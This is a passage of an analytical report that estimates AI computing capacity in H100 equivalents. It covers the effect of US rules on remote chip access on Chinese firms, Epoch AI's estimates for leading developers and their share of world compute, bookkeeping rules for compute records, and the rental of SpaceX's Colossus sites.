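The best available clue to the size of this market is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new US rules on rental will reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If a tenth of that is networking and the rest would have been spent on GB200s at $37,000 each, the lost sales come to between 2.7 and 3.8 million H100e, more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025. This probably overestimates Chinese demand, because the rules also affect other customers in several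 countries. Nvidia says that unmet demand for its newer chips will protect its total revenue. If so, a fall in sales for Chinese use might not show up in its accounts.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rules, which took effect on November 19. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in the unit that export rules use, in which an H100 scores 15,832:

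12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 GB200 GPUs, or just over four NVL72 servers, would reach the threshold. It applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

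The rules could eventually produce the missing figures. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme the US government cannot know how China uses compute. But BIS gave no figure for the amount involved when it announced the rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Nor has it promised to publish what it learns. The rules exempt commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations. Outsiders would find it as hard to separate that work from AI development as they do at Meta.

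### Single organisations

For most Chinese companies, the public evidence supports a minimum or a rough guess, not a total.

| Organisation | Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Press reports on H200 deliveries | About 10,000 H200s | Older, Chinese and rented chips |
| Alibaba | Press reports on licences | US approval to buy H200s | Any number of chips |
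| DeepSeek | Model report and an outside estimate | About 2,000 H800s, perhaps 30,000 H20s | Chips acquired since, and rented ones |
| MiniMax | Prospectus | 9,000–18,000 H100e | Type and location of chips |
| Z.ai | Prospectus | 15,000–29,000 H100e | The company's own hardware |

The last two ranges in the table come from applying the spending method to the companies' prospectuses. In 2025, MiniMax was spending $240 million a year on compute and Z.ai $384 million. At $2 per H100e-hour, those amounts would rent 13,700 and 21,900 H100e. The low end of each range assumes a price of $3.00 and the high end $1.50. The spending figures are averages for part of 2025, and both companies have probably grown since.

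ByteDance almost certainly has far more computing power than either, but the table lists a smaller number for it than for Z.ai because press reports cover only one recent batch of its chips. Ranking Chinese developers by their best-documented holdings would therefore be a mistake.

Planning and procurement records provide some further evidence. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres, though a plan does not show that anyone obtained them. A university's procurement notice from October 2026 lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). Such a notice is good evidence of a price and a buyer, but it would take thousands of notices that size to account for even 10,000 chips.

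## How the estimates fit together over time

Epoch AI estimated the compute of the five largest American frontier developers in different ways, but it used the same unit and dates for all of them, so the results fit in one table. The figures cover the compute each developer uses, including rented chips but not chips that a parent company keeps for other purposes.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, H100e (90% interval) | Growth in 2025 |
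|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | 3.1× |
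| Sum of the medians | 1.46 million | 6.15 million | 4.2× |

The sums are rough. If the errors in the five estimates were unrelated, the true total for 2025 would probably lie between 5 and 7.5 million H100e. Only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for the end of 2023, and Epoch AI converts that capacity to 103,000 H100e. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 17-fold in two years.

Anthropic's growth of 5.7× is less certain than it looks, because its 2024 figure comes from spending and its 2025 figure from power. The same switch of method would cut OpenAI's growth from 4.5× to 3.4×. Using spending for both years gives slightly lower growth for Anthropic, between 4.4× and 5.4×. Its annualised spending rose from about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024 to nearly $13 billion a year later, while the price of an H100e-hour fell from about $1.95 to between $1.30 and $1.60.

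### Which ranks the intervals support

Overlapping intervals can still support a ranking. The chances below assume that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that no two errors are related.

| Claim about the end of 2025 | Rough chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind | 60% |
| Anthropic had more than Meta's laboratory | 70% |
| Google DeepMind had more than Anthropic | 80% |
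| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | 90% |
| Meta's laboratory had more than SpaceXAI | 90% |
| OpenAI had more than Meta's laboratory | 95% |
| Anthropic had more than SpaceXAI | over 99% |

The estimated chance that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic is probably too low, because the errors in the two estimates are related. Both power figures come from OpenAI. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities in both cases, both estimates would fall and OpenAI would still be ahead.

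Google DeepMind's median estimate was higher than OpenAI's at the end of 2024 and lower a year later, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI overtook DeepMind. DeepMind's interval for 2024 contains all of OpenAI's, and the spending method would have put OpenAI first in both years. The 2024 estimates for Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI were too close to rank.

### The share of the world's compute

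Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. A longer lag would also reduce the number of working chips at Google and Meta, so it would be inconsistent to divide the five developers' 6.15 million by 12 million, which would give them just over half of the world's working compute. The table below applies the same lag to the developers' compute and the world total.

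| Time from sale to use | World compute in operation | Used by the five developers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | about 18 million H100e | 6.8 million H100e | 38% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 6.1 million H100e | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 5.7 million H100e | 47% |

These developers therefore used less than half of AI compute in all three cases, as Epoch AI found, though only narrowly in the last. Their share in that case would be about 51% if it included Epoch AI's high estimate of the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the three without a hyperscaler as a parent, used 20 to 30% of the world's total.

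Epoch AI does not try to break down the rest in full. It lists as likely users smaller language model developers and companies that run open-weight models, along with AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

The developers' 38% and the 71% that the hyperscalers owned cannot be added together, since they are largely the same chips.

### Rules for a consistent record

A record that covers several years needs fixed rules, or changes in bookkeeping will look like growth. It should count a chip from when it can start work, not from when the designer sold it. Epoch AI allows half a quarter to two quarters between these dates for assembling and installing the servers. Using the same lag for every quarter would miss changes in how long this takes. CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in the spring of 2025 and at a few weeks by the end of the year, while some GB200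 servers sat unused for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated.

An average lag also gives the wrong answer when some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose that the total number of chips sold triples every year, that a third of the chips start work at once, and that the others wait a year. The fraction in operation is then:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.56

Applying the average wait of eight months to every chip would give only 0.48, because the chips that start at once make up so much of a fast-growing fleet. Epoch AI says detailed evidence on these lags is lacking. Sales figures offer some reassurance, since customers are unlikely to keep buying chips for long if they cannot install them.

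Retired chips should be subtracted from the record. Epoch AI does not do this, but it makes little difference for now. If the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up at most 4% of it. If growth slowed to 50% a year, they could make up 30%, and the record would need an assumption about how long chips last.

Estimates from different dates also have to use the same unit. Epoch AI compared chips by 16-bit speed in its first estimates of companies' capacity, which run to mid-2024, and has since switched to 8-bit speed. Most chips keep the same H100e value, but the value of a chip with no 8-bit mode halves, because its own speed stays the same while the H100's speed in the formula rises from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Unless someone converts the old entries, the switch looks like a loss of compute.

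Any total should count rented chips only once. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs under the company that owns or operates them, and not again under tenants. It also separates deployed chips from those being installed or only announced, so that planned chips are not counted as deployed. Its rule works for tracking who owns chips, but a record of who uses them should list rented chips under the tenant.

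Smuggled chips raise the same problem, because they already appear in Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI added them to the Chinese total on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership. The world total stays correct only if the same number is subtracted from another owner's entry.

Old entries will still need correcting, and readers should be able to see when and why they changed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales gives dates and reasons for the large revisions to its TPU and Trainium2 estimates. The changelog for chip users is less clear. Its only entry is for the initial release on September 3, 2026, and it does not explain why the launch article and the documentation give different figures for SpaceXAI.

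### SpaceX as developer and landlord

Until May 6, 2026, a record of who uses each site could list xAI for both Colossus sites. That day, Anthropic announced that it would use Colossus 1 to serve its paying subscribers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). SpaceX has since rented out parts of Colossus 2 as well, including to Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

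SpaceX has not said how many chips Anthropic gets at Colossus 2 or how many Reflection gets, but the price in Google's contract allows a guess. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwells, they provide about 278,000 H100e, so Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100e. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent 378,000 H100e, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 holds, and Reflection's $150 million would rent 45,000. Applying one price to both sites is reasonable because the SemiAnalysis survey of August 2025 found that an H100 and a GB200 cost about the same per H100e-hour.

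| Part of Colossus 1 and 2 | H100e | Owner | User from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Colossus 1 | 276,000 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Part of Colossus 2 | about 100,000 (guess from price) | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Part of Colossus 2 | about 278,000 | SpaceX | Google |
| Part of Colossus 2 | about 45,000 (guess from price) | SpaceX | Reflection AI |
| The rest | about 690,000 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI |
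| Total | 1.39 million | | |

The table is based on the assumptions that Google's GPUs are at Colossus 2 and that the sites have not grown since June. If both are correct, the two sites have grown 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, but SpaceXAI's own supply has hardly changed from the 635,000 H100e it had then. Attributing both sites entirely to SpaceXAI in a table of users would count about 700,000 H100e twice. Epoch AI estimated SpaceXAI's supply in mid-2026, before Google's rental began, at around 1.1 million H100e. That estimate excludes Colossus 1 but includes Anthropic's part of Colossus 2.

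Google's entry is also uncertain. Alphabet's chief executive has said that rented capacity helps Google supply its large cloud customers. If a customer uses the chips Google rents from SpaceX, a record of users should list the chips under that customer's name, not Google's.

Estimates over time also need a start date for every rental. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, 20 months before Anthropic rented it. The list seems to apply the current user to every earlier date. A history built from it would overstate Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024 by 100,000 H100e, about half of the company's estimated total.

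SpaceXAI's entry could also jump because SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, in 2026. Epoch AI expects to count the two teams' compute together, so unless the record lists Cursor separately, the figure would rise even if no one installed new chips.

### How well earlier estimates held up

Epoch AI first estimated Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022 to mid-2024 at about 3 million H100e and Google's TPUs at about 650,000. If the combined stock of 3.65 million then grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would have reached 6.6 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's current figures imply nearly the same number, about 6.7 million, since they show the stock roughly tripling in 2025 to 20 million.

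The match is slightly closer than it should be, because the later total includes chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which the first estimates left out. AMD's chips alone came to 544,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Compared like for like, the first estimates were probably about 10% too high. That is still a small error for a method that treated every chip Nvidia sold from 2023 onwards as an H100 and allowed for prices from $20,000 to $40,000.

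Leaving out Amazon's chips was reasonable in 2024, when there was no public evidence that Amazon had deployed them on a large scale. By early 2026 Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equal to about 920,000 H100e. An estimate that still left them out would have missed most of Project Rainier.

Meta forecast that it would have 600,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's later estimates for that date are 603,000 for the Nvidia chips Meta owned, 829,000 with AMD chips included, and 562,000 for all the chips in operation. By these estimates, the forecast was almost exact, 28% too low, or 7% too high, depending on which chips Meta meant. The forecast supports the rough size of Epoch AI's estimates but is too vague to test any one of them.

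An informal tally from late 2024 put Google at 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of that year. Epoch AI now estimates 1.36 million, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.71 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on much of the same public information about Nvidia's customers.

Companies' announced plans were less reliable. Elon Musk said that xAI would have 300,000 Blackwell chips running in the summer of 2025, but the Colossus sites had about 30,000 in July and 140,000 at the end of the year. An estimate based on his plan would have been about twice the actual number even in December.

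Press reports of Anthropic's spending were much more accurate. In spring 2026 they put its compute bill at around $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, or $9 billion in total. Anthropic's S-1 later gave $8.945 billion for the two quarters, as EconoTimes reported.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's January 8 estimate of the world total, 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By May, Epoch AI was giving about 20 million for the end of 2025. The January figure probably covered sales only up to the autumn, for which Epoch AI now gives about 16 million, so the difference does not mean that the total grew by a third in four months. Between January and May, Epoch AI also revised its TPU estimate up by roughly 1 million H100e and its Trainium2 estimate down by about 720,000, which together left the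 total almost unchanged.

### The record for 2026

Epoch AI last updated its data on chip users on September 9, 2026, according to its *Leading AI companies*, but its formal estimates stop at the end of 2025. Figures for later dates have to come mostly from spending.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about three times the rate at the start of the year. The number of chips grew less than spending because much of the extra money went on expensive short-term compute. Anthropic's fleet averaged 1.9 to 2.8 million H100e in the quarter, which is 1.6 to 2.4 times the estimate for the end of 2025.

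According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Its compute bill could therefore fall without any loss of chips. Nolan also reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the $70.7 billion it must pay under its commitments over the following 12 months. Money is therefore unlikely to limit its compute in the near future.

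Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times its 2025 bill. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI was spending at an annual rate of about $54 billion in the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's rate was then about 73% of OpenAI's, compared with 42% for all of 2025. The gap in chips probably narrowed less, because Anthropic bought so much compute at short-term prices. At $1.50 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, OpenAI's spending rate would have paid for 3.1 to 4.1 million H100e.

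Outside forecasts from the spring put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. To reach that, OpenAI would have to add 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts. If all the added capacity held Blackwells, at about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, OpenAI's total would reach 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. This conversion is becoming less reliable because Broadcom has begun shipping the first chips OpenAI designed itself, as CRN reported, so Nvidia's sales are a weaker guide to what OpenAI is installing.

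The computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

In May, Epoch AI described what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grew. If two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in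 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

It is not yet clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of working compute rose in 2026 from about 18% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September, total sales grew from 16 million H100e in the autumn of 2025 to about 42 million a year later. Allowing one quarter for chips to be put into operation, about 33 million of those would have been running. The spending figures suggest that the two companies had 5.0 to 6.9 million between them, or 15 to 21% of the compute in operation, which is consistent with a small rise, a small fall or no change.
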